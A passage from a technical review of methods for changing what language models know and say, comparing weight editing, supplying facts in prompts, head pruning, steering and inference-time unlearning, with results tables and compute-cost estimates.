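| Method | Success, one edit | Success | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 36.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

AlphaEdit still worked after the full sequence of edits, while ROME did not. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit then scored 69.5% on edit success and 55.5% on paraphrases, but only 8.6% on implied facts. It also left reasoning largely intact. After 100 edits, mathematics scores had barely changed with AlphaEdit but had fallen almost to zero with ROME.

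Ren and colleagues define locality as giving the same answers as the unedited model to unrelated questions, so the unedited model should score 100%. It scores 15.5%, which suggests that they marked replies against an answer key, the problem that Liu and colleagues found with ZsRE. AlphaEdit's 8.0% is therefore a drop of about half from the unedited model's score, not a drop of 92 points.

Edits can also fail in models that reason in writing. Ren and colleagues found that an edit could make the new answer the most likely next word, yet the model's reasoning would still lead back to the old one. An edit tuned to a short completion may not control a long chain of reasoning that draws on other stored facts.

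They explain the damage through directions in the activations that the model barely uses. For each direction, they compare an edit's effect with the usual size of the activations:

relative change = |c| / (σ / √n)

Here c is the change along the direction, and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations along it over n inputs. Suppose an edit changes the activations by 0.01 along two directions. If the typical size is 5 along the first and 0.001 along the second, the relative change is 0.002 along the first and 10 along the second. Later layers then receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the changes can add up over many edits.

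Larger distortions were associated with lower edit success for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96), but the correlation was not significant for AlphaEdit. Distortion and failure may both grow because the number of edits grows, so the correlations are weak evidence that one causes the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and write that weight edits may still work under carefully constrained conditions.

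Newer editors have made progress on long sequences of edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports an overall score of 64.9% after 40 edits in a row to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though on Llama-3.1-8B the score fell from 67.3% at 20 edits to 59.2% at 40. *ManiEdit* (2026), which writes whole passages into the weights, reports that accuracy on three language tests stays nearly unchanged as edits accumulate, while it collapses with competing methods. Those tests cover sentiment, grammar and whether two sentences mean the same thing, so they show that an edited model can remain usable, but not that it draws the right conclusions from its new facts.

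### Supplying the fact in the prompt

SCR's results suggest that a developer may not need to edit the weights. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, tested supplying facts in the prompt instead, using GPT-J and 2,000 facts from CounterFact. They put each new fact in the prompt with 32 worked examples, chosen from the other records for their similarity to it. The success rate was competitive with that of methods that train the weights, and there were far fewer side effects. They also applied the method to a model with 175 billion parameters. Because the method needs no access to the weights, it works on models that a developer can reach only through a paid service.

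Training can move a fact from the prompt into the model's parameters. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) trains a model to answer without a prompt the way it did with one. On CounterFact, the trained model matched the prompted model on paraphrases and did slightly worse on neighbouring subjects.

### Whether the consequences follow

Changing one fact usually means that others should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of 4,000 edits, RippleEdits, to test this. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then asks six kinds of question:

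- whether the reverse holds, so that Prince is also Nicholas's sibling;
- what the profession of Prince's sibling is;
- who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are (the founder is Prince);
- who the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is, which is Prince's full name;
- whether Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling;
- whether Prince's mother is still the same.

Cohen and colleagues compared three weight-editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, with a prompt that began with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. The weight-editing methods' average scores ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model. The prompt scored more than 10 points higher than ROME in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

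The comparison covers only edits that worked on the direct question and follow-up questions that the model could answer beforehand. It therefore measures the effects of successful edits, not how often edits succeed. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, at most 20% of the prompted edits met these conditions, and Cohen and colleagues left out the prompting results for those two models. The prompt's advantage applies to models that use prompts well enough, which should include most current ones.

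The two methods also failed differently, which matters because declining to answer is usually less harmful than a confident error. When LLaMA got a follow-up question wrong after a prompt, it declined to answer 71% of the time, for example by writing "unknown", and gave a wrong or unrelated answer 18% of the time. After a ROME edit, the figures were 45% and 34.5%. In the remaining cases with both methods, it gave the old answer.

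Well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently, probably because more facts depend on them. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) again found a significant gap between edited facts and the facts they imply. *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which adds written reasoning to in-context editing, notes that performance falls as the number of reasoning steps grows.

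### When the model resists the supplied fact

Supplying a fact in the prompt only helps if the model uses it. Pruning memory heads or steering the model toward the prompt might make that more likely. The conflict experiments offer some evidence, because each false sentence in them acts as a new fact supplied in the prompt. Hagström and colleagues found that PH3 made Pythia-6.9B use CounterFact sentences much more often. A better prompt worked even better, so a developer should try rewording first.

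None of the pruning or steering experiments described so far compared supplying a fact in the prompt with editing the same fact using ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and none used the RippleEdits questions. The closest is *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024), which gave LLaMA2-Chat new facts in the prompt and asked questions that required several steps, while changing the model's activations or its decoding. Those changes were meant to make the model more truthful rather than more reliant on its prompt. The paper concludes that better factuality can make a model less faithful to its context, so an intervention aimed at truthfulness could work against a new fact supplied in the prompt.

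Raising reliance on the prompt could also make a model worse at inferring the consequences of a new fact. Suppose the prompt names a new prime minister and a user asks which party the prime minister leads. The model can take the name from the prompt but must recall the party from its weights. An intervention that suppresses recall could help the model name the prime minister but hurt its answer about the party. Minder and colleagues tested steering on two-step questions, but in their example the passage supplied both facts. Testing questions that combine supplied and stored facts would show whether pruning or steering is safe for this use.

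### A new prime minister by both routes

A model whose training data ended in early 2024 would have stored Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, but Keir Starmer replaced him in July 2024. A developer can edit the weights so that "United Kingdom" and "prime minister" lead to Starmer, or add a dated sentence about the change to relevant prompts. The experiments above suggest how well each method would work, though none tested this case.

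Supplying the fact in the prompt seems to work better than editing it when the question is paraphrased, for example as "Who heads the British government?" ROME scored 96.4% on paraphrases under the lenient comparison of two probabilities, but 57.0% when Llama-3-8B wrote its own answers to reworded QAEdit questions. SCR, which supplies the fact in the prompt, scored 90.0% in the distilled DeepSeek model, although on different questions. Both methods should handle other names for the country well, since accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every RippleEdits setting.

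The prompt has a clearer advantage for facts that follow from the new one. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "What is Keir Starmer's job?" needs a second edit, with Starmer as the subject, and "Is Rishi Sunak still in office?" may need a third. One sentence in the prompt is relevant to all of these questions. If that sentence includes a date, the model can also still answer "Sunak" to "Who was prime minister in 2023?", whereas an edit to the undated fact could overwrite that answer.

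A single ROME edit should do little harm to answers to unrelated questions, such as who leads France. A retrieved sentence does no harm if the system leaves it out of the prompt for those questions. The danger comes from combining an irrelevant sentence with an intervention that makes the model follow its prompt. Hagström and colleagues found that PH3 pruning made models much more likely to change their answers after such a sentence. Any such intervention should therefore run only when the system has found a fact relevant to the question.

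With a hundred new leaders, ROME is no longer a serious option, since a hundred edits in a row nearly wiped out the distilled DeepSeek model's reasoning. AlphaEdit would preserve the reasoning but would probably miss many of the direct questions and most of the implied ones. Putting all hundred sentences in every prompt is also a problem, because *EVEDIT* (2024) found that in-context editing lost accuracy as the number of edits grew and fell behind a fine-tuning method at 59. Retrieving only the relevant sentence avoids this, but the retriever has to recognise which sentence is relevant even when the question doesn't name the country. If someone asks who governs the country that hosted the 2024 Olympics, the system has to look up France.

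If retrieval fails or isn't used, the prompt won't mention Starmer. An edited model can still name him, but the unedited model will answer Sunak, and pruning can't supply the missing name.

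## Suppressing stored text and choosing between stored facts

In the conflict experiments, pruning could change a model's answer because the prompt supplied a different one. Two experiments from 2026 used head interventions without a conflicting prompt. One pruned heads to stop models from reciting their training data, and the other pushed models toward one of two contradictory facts stored in their weights. Developers usually address recitation with machine unlearning, which tries to remove content from a trained model, typically through further training.

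### Pruning heads to stop recitation

Language models can repeat passages of their training data word for word, which may expose private or copyrighted text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) counted a sequence as memorised if a model, given the first k tokens, produced the next k exactly when always choosing the most probable token. The paper used k values of 16, 32 and 50, and tested GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models.

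Their search for heads never looked at the memorised text. Like Zheng and Shi, they trained an on-off gate for every head, but they used a language benchmark and minimised:

max(0, loss with gates − original loss) + λ × (sum of gate values)

The first term penalises pruning that makes the model worse at predicting the benchmark's text, and the second penalises every head that stays on. A head is "redundant" in this sense if the model can predict that text without it, though the head may be essential for something else.

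The researchers ran the search once on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and once on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The table shows how many memorised sequences the models still reproduced with k set to 32. The last column gives the average after pruning the same number of heads at random.

| Model | Benchmark used to choose heads | Heads pruned | Before pruning | Chosen heads pruned | Random heads pruned |
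|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | WikiText | 61% | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | WikiText | 39% | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | WikiText | 37% | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |
| GPT-2 XL | LAMBADA | 47% | 5,540 | 1,133 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LAMBADA | 24% | 20,000 | 6,995 | 7,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LAMBADA | 24% | 20,000 | 7,222 | 7,503 |

(The paper gives identical random-pruning counts for GPT-2 XL in both searches, although the number of pruned heads differs, so one set is probably a copying error.)

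Across all three values of k, pruning the chosen heads reduced recitation by 44% to 94%. Pruning random heads often reduced it about as much, so much of the reduction seems to come from the number of heads removed. Choosing the heads carefully mainly protected the model's language ability. On WikiText, GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 10.08 to 9.16 with the chosen heads pruned but rose to 146.82 with random heads pruned.

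That protection may not extend beyond the benchmark used to choose the heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested each pruned model on a separate part of the same benchmark. They report no LAMBADA scores for heads chosen on WikiText, or WikiText scores for heads chosen on LAMBADA. They also acknowledge that the two benchmarks may not reflect abilities such as factual recall. Pruning can harm factual recall, since PH3 more than halved Gemma-2b's accuracy on book authors while pruning far fewer heads.

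Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested a related intervention more broadly. In one layer at a time, they stopped each token position from attending to any other. In a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, this greatly reduced recitation with little loss on five benchmarks for many of the layers in the last quarter. This supports the idea that late attention layers help models recite text, but bypassing attention in one layer is a much smaller change than pruning 61% of all heads.

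Studies that change the weights show side effects that such tests can miss. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, suppressed recitation by removing selected components of feed-forward weight matrices. Logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text held up, but arithmetic and recalling facts without a text got worse. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, set the smallest attention weights to zero rather than pruning whole heads. This cut the share of sequences that Pythia-12B recited from 2.2% to 0.8%, but raised perplexity from 7.42 to 10.79. Pruning weights in only the last quarter of the layers cut recitation almost as much, to 1.0%, and raised perplexity only to 8.33.

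### Why recitation may be easy to disrupt

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that models recite text when many heads focus sharply on the same earlier tokens and together make one continuation very likely. They counted how often a head put more than 95% of its attention on a single position. In GPT-2 XL, this happened 1.76 times as often on memorised text as on other text, and pruning reduced that ratio to 1.32. Pruning also reduced the logit gap between the two most probable tokens, from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text.

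They call this evidence correlational. Pruning changed both the attention pattern and the model's confidence, which does not show that the change in attention caused the change in confidence. The memorised text was also more predictable than the text they compared it with. They did not examine the feed-forward layers, which may store the passages separately.

Counting only exact copies can also make the improvement look larger than it is. If a pruned model still got each token right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would reproduce a 32-token continuation exactly only about 19% of the time (0.95³²), even though most of the text would still be correct. Other ways of prompting or sampling might also recover the original text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro therefore describe pruning as mitigation rather than unlearning, and don't treat their counts as a privacy guarantee.

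### Two contradictory facts in the weights

A model can also learn two conflicting versions of a fact, for example from an old article and a newer one. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts by writing Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 fictional people and giving 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They used invented names so that the models could not already know the answers.

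They continued training four models on these biographies, and trained a "clean" copy of each on only the first version. They then gave the conflicted models the start of a biography, up to "University of", and kept the cases in which the model chose the second version. For each case, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer and tried four ways of switching the model to the first version:

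- pruning the heads that supported the second answer;
- replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt about someone else, for whom the first answer was correct;
- replacing them with outputs from the clean model on the same prompt;
- using JuICE to amplify the heads that supported the first answer.

They repeated the test on DynamicQA, which covers real subjects, again training the models on contradictory versions of each fact. The table shows how often each intervention switched the answer. Replacing outputs with those from another prompt was impractical here because suitable prompts were hard to find.

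| Model | Pruning, invented people | Other person, invented people | Clean model, invented people | JuICE, invented people | Pruning, DynamicQA | Clean model, DynamicQA | JuICE, DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6% | 77.2% | 68.1% | 96.0% | 43.4% | 47.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 95.9% | 80.5% | 91.5% | 46.2% | 52.6% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 51.6% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
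| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 98.4% | 92.1% | 83.9% | 33.1% | 35.4% | 48.3% |

JuICE did best in every model on DynamicQA, but substituting outputs from another prompt beat it in Llama and Qwen on the invented people. Pruning did worst in every model on both datasets, partly because some heads supported both answers, much as some heads in the JuICE experiments served both memory and the prompt. When Pham and colleagues did not prune those heads, pruning in OPT-2.7B switched 99.4% of the answers about invented people instead of 47.6%. On DynamicQA, keeping those heads made pruning slightly less effective in three models and much less effective in Qwen, where success fell to 20.3%.

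Pham and colleagues chose the heads separately for each question, using both possible answers, so a developer could not expect the same rates from one fixed set of heads. They also looked for heads that ranked among the top contributors on at least half of the questions. Replacing only those heads' outputs with the clean model's switched between 4.7% and 51.5% of the answers about invented people, and between 2.8% and 29.3% on DynamicQA. They conclude that a single circuit for resolving conflicts is unlikely, though a more thorough search might find one.

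Amplifying heads chosen for promoting a particular word might produce that word even when the model has no real memory of it. Repeating the test with a university that appeared in neither of the person's biographies would help rule this out. The clean-model method has limited practical use because anyone who has trained a clean model could use that model directly. The researchers also did not measure the interventions' locality, that is, whether they left unrelated facts unchanged.

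### Suppression and unlearning on the same test

Unlearning is meant to remove the stored content that pruning leaves in the weights. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, compared their own steering method, GUARD-IT, with 12 methods that change the weights. It works in three steps:

1. Group the documents to be forgotten by topic, and store the model's average activation for each group.
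2. When a question arrives, use a small separate text encoder to compare it with the groups. If none is similar enough, run the model unchanged.
3. Otherwise, combine the matching averages into a direction v, leaving out the part that lies along the average activation for text the model should keep. Subtract a multiple of v from the activation h at one layer, then restore h's original length:

new activation = (h − αv) × |h| / |h − αv|

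If h is (3, 4) and αv is (3, 0), the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5). The activation changes direction but keeps its length of 5, so it doesn't disturb later layers by being unusually large or small.

The main test, TOFU, measures how well a model trained on facts about fictional authors can be made to forget some of those authors. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 5% of the authors. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.60 for retained ability and 0.09 for forgetting. Fluency measures whether the model's replies to questions about the forgotten authors are coherent.

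| Version | Changes the weights | Retained ability | Forgetting | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on those authors | – | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| RMU | Yes | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| SatImp | Yes | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| GUARD-IT's gate with an instruction to refuse | No | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| GUARD-IT | No | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

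Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the target answers less likely, destroyed the model. NPO, which treats those answers as rejected replies, did less damage. GUARD-IT suppressed the answers about as well as if the model had never been trained on the authors. It caused no measured loss of ability, but it made replies less fluent. Instructing the model to refuse scored poorly because the model still assigned a high probability to the old answers.

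GUARD-IT's lead did not hold in larger models. When the models had to forget 5% of the authors, a weight-based method called UNDIAL had a better combined score for ability and forgetting at both 3 and 8 billion parameters. UNDIAL was less consistent, though, and the 3-billion-parameter model trained with it forgot almost nothing when the target was 1% of the authors.

Later unlearning requests and lower-precision storage can both undermine weight-based unlearning. Turani and colleagues split the 5% of authors into ten requests, applied in sequence. GUARD-IT's combined score stayed at about 0.6 in both models they tested. With weight-based methods, the score fell to 0.00 in 8 of the 16 combinations of method and model size, because each round of training added to the damage from the previous one. Storing weights at lower precision can also partly undo an unlearning update. GUARD-IT kept working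 in that case because it computed its directions from the lower-precision model.

GUARD-IT's gate recognised only 86% of questions about the forgotten authors, and 74% when the researchers put them inside jailbreak prompts. Any question it misses goes to the unmodified model. The steering can also make forgotten text look less familiar to the model than text it was never trained on, and an attacker who knows this can identify forgotten examples better than chance.

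Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe a similar method, ARIA, which replaces the reply with "I don't know" when a detector recognises forbidden material. If that replacement never leaks anything, all remaining leaks come from material the detector misses, and all lost ability comes from false alarms. They report that ARIA balanced forgetting and retained ability better than four weight-based methods in models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

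### Content that is hidden and content that is gone

A model no longer produces a piece of content if ordinary questions fail to elicit it. The content is gone only if other prompts also fail to elicit it, measurements of the model's activations fail to detect it, and retraining restores it no faster than the same training would teach it to a model that had not been trained on it before. Without that last comparison, it is hard to tell whether retraining recovered content the model still stored or taught it again.

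Unlearning scores usually measure only what a model produces. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that this can be misleading, because the last step of the network can become insensitive to information that earlier layers still carry. *ShadowBench* (2026) found signs that models retain more than their direct answers show after weight-based unlearning. In Qwen3-8B, NPO cut a score for direct recall from 0.311 to 0.112, while one measure of indirect associations with the forgotten subject fell only from 100 to 92.2 and another fell to 64.9. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, unlearning reduced the associations much further but also badly damaged the model.

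*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a different criterion, calling content concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and erased if none can. It counts RMU and NPO as erasure on this basis, though it accepts that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the content. By the same test, pruned content could count as erased for a user who can only send prompts, but it is only concealed for the operator, who can turn the heads back on.

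It is difficult to prove that a model no longer stores some content, even after using a method meant to remove it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to scale and may make the model less useful. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* because they could read the stored knowledge directly from the weights, which nobody can yet do reliably in a large model.

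A developer can also train suppression into the weights. *CRISP* (2025) trains a model to suppress chosen sparse features when it reads about the target subject, while keeping its activations the same on harmless text. Anyone who downloads such a model has no separate intervention to switch off. Deleting GUARD-IT's stored directions, by contrast, restores the original model, so Turani and colleagues recommend the method only for models whose weights stay private.

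## What each kind of control costs to find, run and maintain

A control takes compute or effort to find, to run on each request, and to keep working when the model or the task changes. A method can need little at one of these stages and a lot at another. PH3 needs a long search but then adds no computation to a request. JuICE can find its heads from four examples, but it runs the model twice on every request.

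### Searching for heads

The simplest unit for comparing searches is the forward pass, which is one run of the model on one prompt. PH3 scores a head by swapping in its activation from an altered prompt, so every head needs its own pass. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Two more passes record the original and altered activations, so 200 examples take:

200 × (1,024 + 2) = 205,200 forward passes

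This gives control in one direction only. Scoring the heads for the other source uses a different altered prompt and brings the total to about 410,000. The figure of 200 examples comes from Li and colleagues, who write that PH3 needs that many to identify heads. Jin and colleagues mention 200 examples only for choosing how many heads to prune, so their search may have used a different number.

For comparison, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,048 examples. If the backward pass, which computes the gradients, costs as much as two forward passes, one epoch (one pass through the training data) costs:

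2,048 × (1 + 2) = 6,144 forward-pass equivalents

By this count, the head search takes as much compute as 33 epochs of training. But the gap is narrower than that because a France-and-Rome prompt has about 20 tokens, while each fine-tuning example contains a whole paragraph. If those examples were ten times as long, four epochs would take more compute than the head search. Training also needs more memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate results that a forward pass can discard.

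A more efficient program could also reduce the computation needed for the search. PH3 holds every other head at its original output during a patched run, so the change can't spread from one token to another, and the program would need to recompute only the feed-forward layers at the final token. For a 20-token prompt, that would reduce the work to less than that of 10,000 ordinary passes.

Even the slow version is practical for a model of this size. At an assumed 30 milliseconds per pass, 205,200 passes take an hour and 43 minutes. A developer would probably spend longer writing suitable examples and checking for side effects.

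JuICE uses only four examples, but this cuts the number of passes by less than a factor of fifty, because Li and colleagues write each example in three forms and scale every head both up and down, by several amounts. With one amount in each direction, LLaMA2-7B would need about 24,600 passes, and with three, about 73,700. The developer then has to tune the two multipliers. Li and colleagues tried values that give 24 combinations, and testing them all on 200 prompts, with two runs per prompt, would add 9,600 passes.

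Li and colleagues also tried cutting PH3's search to four examples, which would take about 4,100 passes in LLaMA2-7B. The results depended heavily on the model. LLaMA2-7B's accuracy after a false sentence fell only from 82.0% to 79.0%. But after a false passage, Gemma-2b's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 0.1%, and OLMo-7B's from 62.3% to 24.4%.

Averaging activations to find a steering direction takes much less compute, because one pass records the activations in every layer. Running 200 questions with and without a passage takes 400 passes. The learned direction from Minder and colleagues takes more compute than the fine-tune it starts from.

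### Estimating the effect of each head from gradients

Attribution patching avoids running the model again for every head. It estimates the effect of a swap from the slope of the model's score at the head's current activation:

estimated effect = (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original prompt) × gradient

One backward pass gives the gradient for every head. According to *AtP* (2024), scoring all components on a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For 200 pairs, this takes 800 forward-pass equivalents, about 1/256 of PH3's search. The difference grows with model size. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that the number of passes for exact patching is proportional to the number of examples times the number of components, while for the gradient estimate it is proportional to the number of examples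 alone.

The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes the effect is linear in the head's output. Suppose an answer's lead is 2a − 0.5a², where a is the head's output, and the swap moves a from 0 to 2. The slope at 0 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true effect is 2 because the curve flattens as a increases.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that this kind of curvature accounts for most of the error, and that one more calculation, a Hessian-vector product, can estimate it. In the invented example, this correction subtracts 2 and gives the right answer.

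Another solution is to average the slope over several points. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten points between the actual activation and zero. That range suits pruning, which sets a head's output to zero. Ten forward and backward passes for each of 200 examples would take about as much compute as 6,000 forward passes, if each pass covered all the heads.

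A few components may also cause most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components caused 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that errors on one set of prompts closely tracked errors on another. A developer could therefore estimate the effects of most heads and exactly patch only the few with the largest errors. Patching 20 heads exactly on 200 examples takes about 4,000 passes.

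| Search in LLaMA2-7B | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|
| PH3, 200 examples, one direction | 205,200 |
| JuICE, 4 examples, three amounts each way | 73,700 |
| JuICE, 4 examples, one amount each way | 24,600 |
| PH3, 4 examples, one direction | 4,100 |
| Attribution patching, 200 examples | 800 |
| Averaged steering direction, 200 questions | 400 |
| For comparison: one epoch of fine-tuning on 2,048 examples | 6,144 |

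(The table leaves out the cost of tuning settings such as the number of heads or the steering strength, and counts short and long prompts alike.)

Jin and colleagues got much worse results when they chose heads by a gradient score, which multiplied each head's output by its gradient and ignored the sign. Attribution patching also uses gradients, but it compares each head's activations on two prompts. Jin and colleagues did not test it, so it remains unclear whether it would select the same heads as PH3.

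### The cost of each request

A fixed prune adds almost no computation to a request, and can save a little if the developer deletes the heads instead of multiplying their outputs by zero. Removing 5% of LLaMA2-7B's heads would delete 51 heads and about 107 million weights, or 1.6% of the model. Standard software may need changes to benefit from this, because the layers would have different numbers of heads.

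Steering at one layer requires 4,096 additions per steered token, which is trivial beside the billions of multiplications in a forward pass. A merged adapter adds no computation. An instruction to use the passage adds perhaps 15 tokens to the prompt. The ten solved examples that Minder and colleagues put in the prompt add ten paragraphs of processing unless the software has stored the results from an earlier run.

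JuICE and context-aware decoding cost much more because they need a second run. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, of which 1,900 are a retrieved passage:

| Control | Prompt tokens processed | Runs per token of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prune, constant steering or merged adapter | 2,000 | 1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 2,100 | 2 |
| JuICE | 4,000 | 2 |

Context-aware decoding repeats only the question, so its second run is much shorter than the first when the passage is long, while JuICE repeats the whole input. Li and colleagues write that storing the first run's outputs "may slightly affect inference speed and increase memory overhead", and that JuICE may not suit applications where efficiency is most important. They don't report measured times, and "slightly" seems optimistic for a method that doubles the number of runs.

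The saved head outputs take only about 10 MB for 20 heads and 2,000 tokens. Long replies add more to memory use. To avoid reprocessing the prompt for every new token, a model stores vectors called keys and values for each earlier token. These take about 1 GB for 2,000 tokens in LLaMA2-7B at 16-bit precision. JuICE's two runs produce different keys and values after the first changed head, so the model may need nearly twice that memory.

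Running a control soon takes more computation than finding it. Three epochs of the fine-tune take about as much computation as 18,400 forward passes. With prompts of the same length and one-word answers, JuICE would use that much extra computation after about 18,400 requests, not counting its search. A fine-tune with a merged adapter therefore uses less computation than JuICE for any busy service. A fixed prune or a steering vector does not share JuICE's disadvantage.

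### Serving different users and getting access

A system often processes many requests in one batch, and they may need different controls. Pruning and steering can in principle handle this easily. To prune, the software multiplies each request's head outputs by a row of zeros and ones specific to that request. To steer, it adds a shared vector, scaled separately for each request. Pruning a batch of 256 requests to LLaMA2-7B takes only 262,144 of these zeros and ones.

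A merged adapter can't do this. Separate adapters can, but the *LoRazor* measurements showed that they slow the system as their number grows. This slowdown matters little for controlling source reliance, because a developer would need only one or two adapters, such as one that favours the prompt and one that favours memory.

Serving software also supports adapters better than changes to activations, which usually require extra code. Jin and colleagues used baukit, a research toolkit for reading and altering a model's activations, with the general-purpose Transformers library. Such code works well for experiments but is not designed to serve many users at once.

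A developer could rewrite a fixed prune as a low-rank change to the weights and run it on adapter software, but this would waste storage. A list of 51 heads fits in less than a kilobyte, while the equivalent adapters would hold 53 million numbers and take about 107 MB. JuICE can't be rewritten this way because what it adds to a head depends on the first run.

Interventions can also make it harder to reuse a document's keys and values across requests. If several users ask about the same document, a server can process it once and store them. PH3 prunes heads at every token, so the server would need one stored copy for pruned requests and another for ordinary ones. Most adapters would also require separate copies. Minder and colleagues steer only at the final token, so requests with opposite settings could share one copy.

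Pruning heads or adding vectors requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models usually don't have. A company can sell fine-tuning without revealing the weights, so customers who could never run PH3 can still update parameters. Context-aware decoding needs only the output scores, but it needs them for the whole vocabulary, and services usually return few or none. Most users of closed models can therefore control source reliance only by changing the prompt. The company could offer steering as a setting, since the user would have to supply only one number.

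### Replacing the model and undoing the change

A list of heads from one model is meaningless in another, because heads don't correspond across models. LLaMA2-7B, for example, has 32 layers of 32 heads, while LLaMA2-13B has 40 layers of 40. Jin and colleagues therefore scored the heads separately in each of their eight models. Repeating the search in all eight, with 200 examples per model, would take about 1.7 million passes for each direction.

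A head-by-head search takes more compute on larger models because they have more heads and each pass takes longer. Moving from LLaMA2-7B to LLaMA2-13B would roughly triple the compute needed for the search but only double the compute needed for a fine-tune. Gradient estimates avoid the extra passes, so they become more useful as models grow.

An adapter is also specific to one set of weights, so a developer who switches models has to train it again. The developer can reuse the training examples, or the examples for a head search, but has to check which of the stored answers the new model knows.

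Updates within a model family may be easier to handle, since the direction from Minder and colleagues also worked in some other versions of the same model. After each update, a developer could rerun the control on a few hundred conflict and no-conflict prompts, which takes far less work than a new search, and repeat the search only if the scores drop. The same check makes sense after a change to the prompt template, because wording strongly affects which source the model relies on.

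Edited facts need more upkeep than a control over which source the model uses. A company that has edited 1,000 facts into a model has to redo the edits when it replaces the model and make another whenever a fact changes. If it keeps the facts as text and adds them to prompts, it can update a fact by rewriting a sentence and use the same text with the next model.

Turning off pruning or a steering vector, or detaching a separate adapter, restores the original model exactly. A developer can subtract a merged adapter from the weights, but rounding may leave small differences. Full fine-tuning leaves no compact record of the change, so the only simple way to undo it is to restore a saved copy of the original weights, which takes up about 13.5 GB for LLaMA2-7B.

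A developer who saves the weight change from a single edit can undo it by subtracting that change. Removing one edit from a long sequence is harder. If a developer makes 100 ROME edits and later subtracts the tenth, the next 90 may no longer work as intended, because ROME calculated them for a model that contained the tenth. The safest approach is to restore the original weights and make the other 99 edits again.
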